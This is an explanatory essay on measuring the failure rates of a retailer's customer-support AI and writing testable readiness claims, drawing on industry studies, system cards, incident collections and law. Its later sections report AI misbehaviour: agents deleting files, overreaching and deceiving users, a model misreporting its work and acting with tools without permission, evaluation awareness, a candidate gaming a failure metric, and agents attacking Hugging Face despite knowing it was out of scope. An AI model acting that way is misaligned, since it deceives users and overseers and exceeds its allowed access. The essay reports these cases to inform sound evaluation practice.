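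The people who deal with the consequences of a failure should help define it. A false refund promise costs the customer money, and support staff have to take an angry call while the finance team corrects the payment. Developers working alone might list wrong facts and rude replies but overlook the customer who has to explain the same problem three times. For each failure, the retailer writes a definition, a borderline example and the highest rate it will tolerate. It might accept clumsy wording in 2% of conversations but a false refund promise in only 0.1%.

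The retailer then draws a random sample of its past conversations. It should keep those that customers abandoned or staff took over, because they are often hard. Several staff members independently label the failures in a few hundred of the sampled conversations.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, had three analysts label each example and write down their reasons, then used the majority label. The written reasons help show whether people disagree because someone missed a detail or because the definition is unclear. If two of the retailer's staff read "your refund should arrive soon" as a promise and a third does not, the retailer should rewrite the definition before it counts anything.

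Next, the retailer replays the sample through the full system, including its instructions and tools, and checks the hidden outcomes as it did with the 400 cases. A simulated customer can continue a conversation after the first new reply. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) explains how Keeta, a food-delivery service owned by the Chinese company Meituan, keeps such a test realistic. The simulated customer is given only information a real one could have seen, so it disputes a delivery only after the assistant has said that the order arrived. Like the retailer, Keeta counts a refund only if the business system carried it out.

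### How much a clean run proves

If the assistant makes no failures in n conversations, the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a trial of 3,000 conversations produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%. At that rate, the retailer could still have 50 failures a month, and the assistant would get through 3,000 conversations without a failure 5% of the time.

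The retailer needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs, the retailer needs about 47,000 conversations in total to support the same claim. Most businesses cannot rule out rarer faults before launch. Ruling out a fault at 0.003%, the threshold that Williams and colleagues set for detecting new misbehaviour in ChatGPT, would take about 100,000 conversations without a failure, or two months of the retailer's traffic.

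The formula assumes that conversations fail independently. If the 3,000 conversations come in groups of ten that always pass or fail together, such as ten questions about the same delayed van, they provide only 300 independent observations. The limit then rises to 1%, or 500 failures a month. The retailer can reduce this problem by sampling across many days, products and customers.

It also assumes that future traffic will resemble the sample. Suppose the assistant fails in 1% of conversations about gifts and 0.05% of all others. If gifts account for 2% of conversations in September and 20% in January, monthly failures rise from about 35 to 120 even though the assistant hasn't changed. A retailer that records failures separately for each type of request can recalculate the total for the mix of requests it expects.

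### Correcting an automatic grader

Few businesses can have staff read 30,000 conversations, and many instead use a language model as a grader to flag failures. When failures are rare, most of the flags can be wrong even if the grader is good. The table shows a month in which the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the grader flags 80% of failures and 0.5% of good replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
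|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good replies | 250 | 49,700 | 49,950 |

Only 40 of the 290 flags, or about 14%, are real. The flagged share is 0.58%, almost six times the true failure rate.

Pinterest has the same difficulty when it estimates how often users see content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that when the true rate is 0.1%, a grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items produces about as many false detections as real ones. They therefore focus on reducing false flags while keeping the share of violations caught above a minimum.

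The retailer can correct the count with a hand-labelled sample. Staff compare their own labels with the grader's to estimate r, the share of failures it catches, and f, the share of good replies it wrongly flags. Then

true failure rate = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

In the example, this gives (0.58% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%), or about 0.1%. This corrected rate depends heavily on f. An estimate of 0.4% for f would more than double it, and an estimate of 0.6% would make it negative.

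*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimates of r and f. If the retailer's estimates came from 50 known failures and 2,000 good replies, the interval for the failure rate would run from zero to nearly 0.5%, or more than 200 failures a month. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from f, so labelling more failures would barely narrow the interval.

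When failures are rare, staff do better to read every flagged conversation. They would find the 40 real failures among the 290 flagged and would only have to estimate how many the grader missed. If the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures in an earlier test, its true catch rate is probably between 67% and 89%, which puts the month's total at roughly 45 to 60. This assumes that the grader catches new failures as easily as the known ones. Staff can avoid that assumption by reading 2,000 random conversations that the grader did not flag. If they find no failures, the grader could still have missed up to 75 that month, so the total would be between 40 and about 115.

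The hand-labelled sample has to come from the traffic the retailer wants to measure. Dobi and colleagues warn that validation sets chosen for convenience can misstate a grader's error rates. Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. Nubank's improved graders agreed with its analysts on 73% to 89% of test examples, which may be enough for common faults such as long-winded replies. But a grader that wrongly flagged 11% of good replies would give the retailer about 5,500 false flags a month.

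### Releasing the assistant in stages

Nubank first gives each new version to 1% of its traffic. For the retailer, that would mean 500 conversations a month. An assistant that failed once in 1,000 conversations would have a 61% chance of showing no failure in that time. The 1% stage is useful for catching obvious faults, such as a broken connection to the order database, before they affect many people. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives 10% as an example of a first live stage, with automatic rollback if results get worse. At 10%, the retailer would have 5,000 conversations a month and would almost certainly see a fault that occurred once in 1,000.

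The retailer should run each stage as an A/B test, assigning customers to a version at random and keeping them on it throughout. An outside event such as a courier strike will then affect both groups, so it is unlikely to distort the comparison.

The retailer also has to decide in advance what will end the trial. A single refund paid to a stranger might be enough, but for less serious errors it can set a limit. If it tolerates wrong refunds in 0.1% of conversations, it should expect about five in 5,000, and it can count them by checking every payment record. A rule to roll back at ten would stop an assistant with an error rate of exactly 0.1% about 3% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.3% about 93% of the time. Staff can check the count every day without causing extra false alarms, because the count never goes down. The rule can't show that the assistant met the standard, since nine wrong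 refunds would not trigger it.

If refunds take ten days, a customer who receives a false promise on the last day of the trial will not find out until the second week after it ends. The retailer should wait for such problems to surface before it extends the new version to half of its customers and then to all of them. Throughout, it should keep the old version ready and set a low refund limit on the new one.

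### Test results and results at work

Keeta's records show how well a careful test can predict customers' reactions. Between July and October 2026, the company compared six successive versions of its own model, CARE-31B, with GPT-5.4, which had been running its customer service. It scored each version on the same 559 simulated cases, then split live traffic in seven regions between that version and GPT-5.4. Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings that were four or five stars.

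| Version | Simulated cases passed | Cases with a confirmed failure | Live satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 93.0% | 6.4% | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 93.1% | 4.4% | −8.0 points |
| V2 | 94.6% | 4.7% | −4.9 points |
| V3 | 95.3% | 4.5% | −3.1 points |
| V4 | 95.2% | 4.1% | +0.3 points |
| V5 | 94.1% | 2.0% | +1.7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8% | 4.6% | |

Test results and live satisfaction both improved over the five updates, but the test was a poor guide to how individual updates would affect satisfaction. V1 had about a third fewer confirmed failures in testing than V0 and slightly fewer than GPT-5.4, yet it trailed GPT-5.4 in live satisfaction by more than any other version. V3 and V4 had almost the same test results, but V3 was three points behind GPT-5.4 on that measure and V4 was level with it.

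Chance may explain some of these swings, because few customers left ratings. Jiang and colleagues' significance test for V0 implies a margin of error of about four points either way. The leads of V4 and V5 are too small to distinguish from zero. V5's test result probably overstates its performance a little, because Keeta chose it from four candidates using the same 559 cases.

One score is not enough to judge a candidate. Another candidate, trained with DPO, had confirmed failures in only 1.9% of cases because it handed customers to staff at the first turn. It passed only 15.1% of the simulated cases.

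Nubank's results support offline testing more strongly. Gupta and colleagues compared 11 versions of an assistant that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions with fewer failures in offline tests generally had a higher Net Promoter Score, which reflects how likely customers are to recommend a service. The two best versions cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the customer score by 37 points, while another version barely improved on either measure.

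These differences were large, however. The first version could only search help pages and transfer customers, whereas later ones could track a card and order a replacement. Nubank also used the test scores to drop unpromising versions before release, so the study cannot show whether Nubank dropped any that customers would have liked. A retailer choosing between two similar versions is closer to Keeta's position.

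A business can improve its predictions by comparing them with the results of its own earlier releases. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, did this for an assistant at Meta, using a test that predicted whether users would return. They checked 113 predictions against later live experiments. Of the 72 firm predictions based on the raw test score, 24 were right and 31 were in the wrong direction. After the team calibrated the score on earlier experiments, 58 of 75 firm predictions were right and none were in the wrong direction.

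Most of that improvement came from labeling whether the new model was in a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. When both were in the same tier, calibration made no clear difference, so the retailer would gain less from this method when it changes only its system prompt. It would also need a better outcome to predict, because a customer who returns within six hours to ask about a promised refund would count as a success.

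### What each signal misses after launch

If the assistant makes 50 false refund promises in a month and one affected customer in ten complains, the retailer hears of five. Complaints supply details that staff would not have thought to look for, but they arrive late, and customers who give up or never learn that the assistant was wrong do not complain. At Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the measured share of views that went to rule-breaking content.

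Ratings arrive sooner, but they can be higher for an assistant that promises too many refunds. Jiang and colleagues decided against training on satisfaction ratings partly because most customers don't leave one, and those who do may be judging the courier or the food. A fall in ratings is still a reason to read conversations, though steady ratings are only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The rate of escalation to staff can rise because the assistant is getting worse or because it is getting better at recognising cases it should not handle. Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can also raise its assistant's satisfaction score by passing difficult or frustrated customers to people. A falling rate could mean that the assistant solves more problems or that customers can't find out how to reach a person. Staff should read some escalated conversations and some in which the customer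 asked for a person and did not get one.

Reversed decisions, such as refunds that staff later cancel and refusals that they overturn, are strong evidence of error because someone has examined the case. They also show how much the error cost. But they cover only the decisions that somebody challenged. If the assistant wrongly refuses a return and the customer accepts the refusal, the error does not appear among the reversals.

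Only random audits give every conversation a known chance of being reviewed. But staff can read too few conversations to find rare failures often. If they read 400 a month, they would find a failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations about twice in five months.

Dobi and colleagues get around this by sampling risky items more heavily, then weighting each sampled item to correct for the imbalance. If the retailer has 5,000 refund conversations a month and 45,000 others, its staff could read 300 refund conversations and 100 others. Each refund conversation they read then counts as about 17, and each of the others as 450. If all 50 failures occurred in refund conversations, staff would find three on average, which gives the correct estimate of 50 in total. Reading 100 of the other conversations is only a weak check, but without it staff would miss any new fault outside refunds.

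Keeta divides its reviewers' time in a similar way. They examine the most suspicious conversations, some borderline ones, and some that look harmless or belong to rare types. If they reviewed only the most suspicious, they would keep finding faults that the screening model already recognises. Before retraining the model, Keeta also checks whether each confirmed failure came from the model, its instructions, a tool or the grader.

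### What public incident reports can establish

A business can also learn from other people's failures. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* is a searchable collection of 3,607 user-reported incidents of AI agents misbehaving. The reports come from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, and a language model sorted them into categories that can overlap. It labelled 1,566 as overeagerness (the agent did more than the user wanted), 622 as destructive actions and 328 as sycophancy. It rated 121, or 3.4%, as severe and about 79% as negligible or minor.

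The site describes the entries as "Reports, not verified events". Still, a behaviour described in many independent accounts probably occurs, and a single detailed account can be enough to justify a test. After reading about agents that deleted files without permission, the retailer might check whether its assistant can cancel an order the customer only asked about.

The collection cannot show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks they performed. The 121 severe incidents would amount to about 12 per million tasks if agents had performed 10 million tasks, and about 0.12 per million if they had performed a billion. Unreported incidents would raise either figure. The 3.4% cannot be read as the share of failures that are severe, because people may be more likely to post about a deleted database than a clumsy answer. The sources also overrepresent programmers, so a shortage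 of complaints about refunds would not show that a shop's agent will handle them well.

The reports also do not establish why the agents misbehaved. An accompanying essay, also called *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, describes the collection as examples of reward hacking, which it defines broadly enough to include overeagerness, and traces them to training that rewards high scores. The site's classifier used a narrower definition and labelled only 217 reports (6%) as reward hacking. A user who finds files missing usually cannot tell whether the agent learned in training to ignore limits, misread an instruction or received a wrong result from a tool.

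A smaller catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. Of these, 25 involved both overreach and deception. Because the cases were selected more closely, they are more useful for designing tests, but the proportion of 25 in 44 cannot be used to estimate how often agents deceive people in ordinary work.

The complaints the retailer receives are also self-selected, but it knows how many conversations they came from. If staff confirm 12 complaints of false refund promises in a month with 50,000 conversations, the failure rate was at least 0.024%. The retailer can then use the random audits to estimate how much higher the rate might be.

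## Writing and judging a claim that a system is ready

At the end of its trial, the retailer has failure counts and payment records, which someone has to turn into a statement that managers can approve. If the vendor's brochure describes the model as "aligned with human preferences and ready for production", no trial result could prove that description false, because it doesn't specify whose preferences it means, what the assistant will do or how many mistakes would still count as ready.

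Real sales language can be just as hard to test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has the headline "A new standard for professional work". A headline doesn't need to give an error rate, but a manager who copies this one into an approval form hasn't specified what the system is approved to do.

### What a testable claim states

A testable readiness claim names the task, the users and the failure it concerns. It gives the rate of that failure with a range, identifies the version and set-up that produced the rate, and lists the events that would end the claim. The retailer could replace the brochure's sentence with this:

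> The assistant answers customers who write in English about orders, returns and refunds, and can pay refunds of up to $20. In October 2026 it handled 25,000 randomly assigned conversations. In 12 of them (0.05%, 95% interval 0.03% to 0.08%) it told a customer that a refund was on its way, but no payment followed within ten days. The retailer's limit, set before the trial, is 0.1%. The claim applies to the model snapshot of 10 September 2026 with system prompt 14, the current order tool and the current returns policy. It lapses if any of these changes, if gift returns exceed 5% of conversations, or if staff confirm more than 50 such failures in a month.

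The retailer has to set the limit before the trial, or it will be tempted to choose one that the result meets. The condition about gifts is needed because an October trial includes few of the returns that arrive in January.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which conversations the trial included. If the retailer's search found only four in five broken promises, the true count would be about 15, and the top of the range would rise to about 0.105%, just over the limit. A claim should therefore include how staff looked for failures and how many they probably missed. This claim also covers only one kind of failure, so wrong delivery dates and leaked addresses would each need their own rate and limit.

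Industries such as aviation and nuclear power go further and write safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk". OpenAI presents them as a goal and accepts that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI. A shop doesn't need a document on that scale, but it can write down each premise that connects its evidence to its conclusion, so that a colleague can challenge the weakest one.

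### Four common claims and their missing premises

A fact about a product is evidence that it is ready only if the fact is more likely to be true of ready products than of unready ones. Suppose one in five of the products the retailer looks at is ready for its use. Nearly all of them are "trained with human feedback", so after reading that phrase the retailer should still put the chance that a product is ready at 20%. But if the product passes a test that 95% of ready products and 30% of unready ones would pass, the chance rises to 44%.

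**"Trained with human feedback"** counts in a system's favor, as InstructGPT's lead over GPT-3 showed. To conclude that the system is "ready for this use", the retailer also needs to believe that the annotators could tell right answers from wrong ones on questions like its customers', and that training stopped before the score diverged from the annotators' judgment. The first is doubtful for refund questions if the annotators never saw an order record.

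**"Preferred by users"** means that some people liked this version more than some alternative. User ratings have known weaknesses, as the GPT-4o update showed, but even when votes are honest and well informed, a rare fault barely affects the result. Suppose a new version would win 60% of comparisons if it never wrongly promised a refund, but it does so in 0.5% of conversations and loses every one of those. Its win rate drops to 59.7%. The retailer would need about 100,000 votes to reduce the margin of error to that 0.3-point difference, and at 50,000 conversations a month the new version would make 250 false promises a month. A claim that the version is ready also needs evidence that it stays within a limit on serious failures, which someone has to measure separately.

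**"Passed safety tests"** is more informative than the other claims when the vendor publishes the tests, because a buyer can compare them with the job. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of jailbreaks, hidden instructions planted in material the model reads, mental health conversations and obedience to restrictions. One test, listed under avoiding deceptive interactions with users, involves a broken search tool, which is the closest item on the list to an order database that times out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has long sections on biological, chemical and hacking capabilities, which matter a great deal to the public but have little bearing on answering customers' questions about orders.

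The retailer therefore has to add that the tests cover its own failures, that the model behaves the same with the retailer's prompt and tools, and that it behaves the same when nobody is testing it. The last assumption has become harder to make. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card's summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

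**"Already used by millions"** is good evidence against faults that are both common and conspicuous, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which ChatGPT's users noticed within a weekend. It's poor evidence about errors that users cannot see. If a product handles a million conversations a day and gives a believable wrong answer in one of every thousand, it misleads 1,000 people daily and can stay popular for years. Wide use would be much stronger evidence for payment software, where each error makes somebody's account balance visibly wrong. To rely on wide use as evidence for an assistant, the retailer needs to believe that the millions were doing similar work with the same version, that they could recognise a failure, and that somebody counted their reports.

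### How OpenAI decided against GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers face a similar decision, and usually only their approvals become public. On 28 September 2026, however, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The company had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports the confirmation and the reasons given by Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

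*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, gives the fullest account. Jain told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

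An assistant that finishes more tasks unaided, asks fewer questions and misreports what it did should worry a retailer more than a model that is simply bad. It would close a lot of tickets, but its errors would surface later, in the payment records.

A buyer can learn little from the decision about the safety of the models OpenAI does release. Jain described GPT-6.1 Astra as a regression, which is a comparison with the previous model, and that standard changes with each release. A buyer needs to know how often a fault actually occurs. If a developer let each release be up to 10% worse than the last on some fault, the fault could become 61% more common over five releases without any of them failing the comparison.

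OpenAI published the system card for its next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. By OpenAI's own summary, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. So OpenAI stopped one model partly for misreporting its actions, then released another whose reports had also got worse in one way. The two decisions are consistent if GPT-6.1's decline was much larger, but the word "regressed" doesn't indicate how large it was. Mowshowitz takes the harsher view that similar scores mean lost ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve and because GPT-6 Astra already seemed badly misaligned to him.

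The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out a procedure for the most dangerous capabilities. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the same leaders who run the business accept or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The standard can also change. Fortune (2025) reported that the same update let OpenAI consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again by August 2026. A vendor that says a model passed should specify which version of the rules it used.

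Some of these checks take money and time. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and has put its largest planned training run on hold while it gathers more evidence of alignment. These are reasons to think that the company takes the risk of severe harm seriously, but they aren't evidence that the retailer's assistant will correctly state the 30-day limit on returns.

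### Legal duties of the model's developer

The law also treats severe risks from a model separately from errors in a particular product. OpenAI (2026) says its safety practices have to match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separates these duties from the company's voluntary practices, which may define catastrophic risk differently.

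The EU AI Act itself is more useful to a retailer because Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. Article 55 also requires developers whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them and report serious incidents. Neither article requires developers to promise that a model suits a particular shop.

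### Legal duties of the business that deploys it

The Act's strictest performance requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. It sets no minimum score, but the provider must state the accuracy levels and the metrics behind them in the instructions for use, which comes close to a legal duty to make a testable claim.

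Most of these duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. A business planning around either date should check it against the current text of the Act.

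Annex III includes hiring and credit scoring but not ordinary customer service, so Article 15 would not cover a retailer's assistant that answers questions about parcels. It would cover the same model if the retailer used it to rank job applicants. The system's provider must then comply, and this may not be the company that trained the model. A retailer that builds a hiring tool on a bought model and puts it into service under its own name is the provider and has to meet Article 15 itself. If it buys a finished tool, it is a deployer, and Article 26 requires it to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months.

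A simpler rule in Article 50 does apply to the support assistant. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to identify themselves to people as AI systems, unless that is obvious.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and it expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. In 2025 it acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on general-purpose text in independent testing, and that its model had been trained to classify only academic writing. The settlement bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. The FTC had earlier accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether its output matched a human lawyer's, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

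Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the facts. The Workado case is still a useful warning that a figure can be accurate for the tested material but misleading for everything else. The rule applies to whoever makes the claim, whether that is a vendor telling the retailer its model is 98% accurate or the retailer repeating the figure to shoppers.

A business may also have to pay for what its chatbot tells a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after a grandmother died. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline's policy ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

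Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's information, and that the chatbot had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

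The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was small. Fifty such awards a month would come to about C$32,500, though few customers would bring a case over a purchase as small as a pair of shoes. The tribunal's reasoning matters more to the retailer. The tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care, and a retailer facing the same question would want to produce a dated trial, a limit and a record of audits, because a brochure calling the model "aligned with human preferences" would do little to show such care.

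### Whether to rely on general models yet

Some critics think today's general models are not fit to rely on, however carefully a claim of readiness is worded. The economist Acemoglu (2026) argues in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* that the labs are producing a "distorted" intelligence. He says they use reinforcement learning to optimize imperfect measures such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark scores, and they readjust one large model for each new purpose. Training it for coding may therefore change how it behaves in customer service in ways nobody can foresee. He compares the leading models to cars with impressive engines and faulty brakes, and thinks people should wait until they are roadworthy.

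Acemoglu's main example is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its intended scope, then decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it"). This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on instructions, since the agent understood the limit before breaking it. If he is right, a buyer's tests are also less reassuring than they look, because the results might no longer hold after the vendor's next round of training.

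He accepts that the models are too complex for anyone to be sure that training on narrow measures distorts them in this way. Experiments where cheating learned on one kind of task spread to other behaviour give the idea some support. He proposes using simpler measures that are harder to game, and confining models to well-defined fields such as legal work. He prefers purpose-built models in principle, but thinks it is more realistic to build applications that use only some of a general model's abilities.

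This more realistic version solves only part of the problem. An application that can only look up orders and pay $20 refunds still runs on a model whose training Acemoglu distrusts, so the restrictions limit the damage but don't correct the cause. A narrow field doesn't guarantee a good measure either, because an assistant that only closes tickets can still close them falsely. Building a specialised model isn't a quick way to get quality. Keeta's customer-service model trailed the general GPT-5.4 with customers through four versions before matching it.

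Developers reply that they cannot find every fault before release. OpenAI's February 2025 update on its safety commitments (OpenAI, 2025) lists "iterative deployment" as part of its approach. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that real-world use helps it spot problems and learn what matters most to users. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI describes first containing a model in isolated research environments, then testing and monitoring it internally, and only then offering it to the public with further protections.

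The best argument for this view is that a rare fault, such as one that affects one reply in 100,000, will hardly ever appear in a laboratory test or in a confined system with few users. Calculator hacking, for example, was discovered in real traffic. Developers also need real outcomes to check their forecasts of misbehaviour against, so a developer that never released anything could not learn how far to trust its own tests.

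But people suffer the effects of each fault until someone finds it, and most of them never agreed to help with testing. The argument also depends on someone seeing the error and acting on it. OpenAI's staff measured the rise in uses of the word "goblin" in November but took no action until the habit grew, a delay that did little harm because the word was harmless.

The retailer can estimate what a similar delay would cost:

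loss before correction = conversations before discovery × failure rate × cost that nobody can recover

Suppose a fault affects one in 1,000 of the retailer's conversations, and staff find it after two weeks, when it has occurred 25 times in 25,000 conversations. If each case costs $2 of staff time to correct, the retailer has lost $50. If each is a $20 refund that it can't recover, it has lost $500. If each is a wrong answer about whether a face cream contains nut oil, 25 people have received false information about an allergen, and there is no sensible dollar figure for the harm each could suffer.

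| Use | Cost of an error | Can the retailer undo it? | Suitable approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying where a parcel is | A second message | Yes | Staged release with monitoring |
| Paying refunds up to $20 | At most $20 each | Sometimes | Staged release, with every payment checked |
| Cancelling an order | The item may sell out | Not always | The customer confirms first |
| Ranking job applicants | A lost job | Rarely, and few applicants would know | A narrow tool, with people making the decision |
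| Answering allergy questions | Possible injury | No | Fixed text from the supplier's data |

The developers' argument fits the first two rows, where errors do little damage and are soon noticed. Acemoglu's argument fits the last two, where the retailer would either learn about a fault from someone already harmed or never learn of it.

The retailer can also move a use from one group to the other by changing the system around the model. If it holds each cancellation for an hour and sends the customer a message with a button to reverse it, most mistaken cancellations do no harm. A daily cap on total refunds limits how much a fault can cost before staff arrive in the morning. Each change lets the retailer accept a higher failure rate, although the model itself is no more reliable. The written claim should list both changes as part of the set-up so that nobody later removes them to save time.
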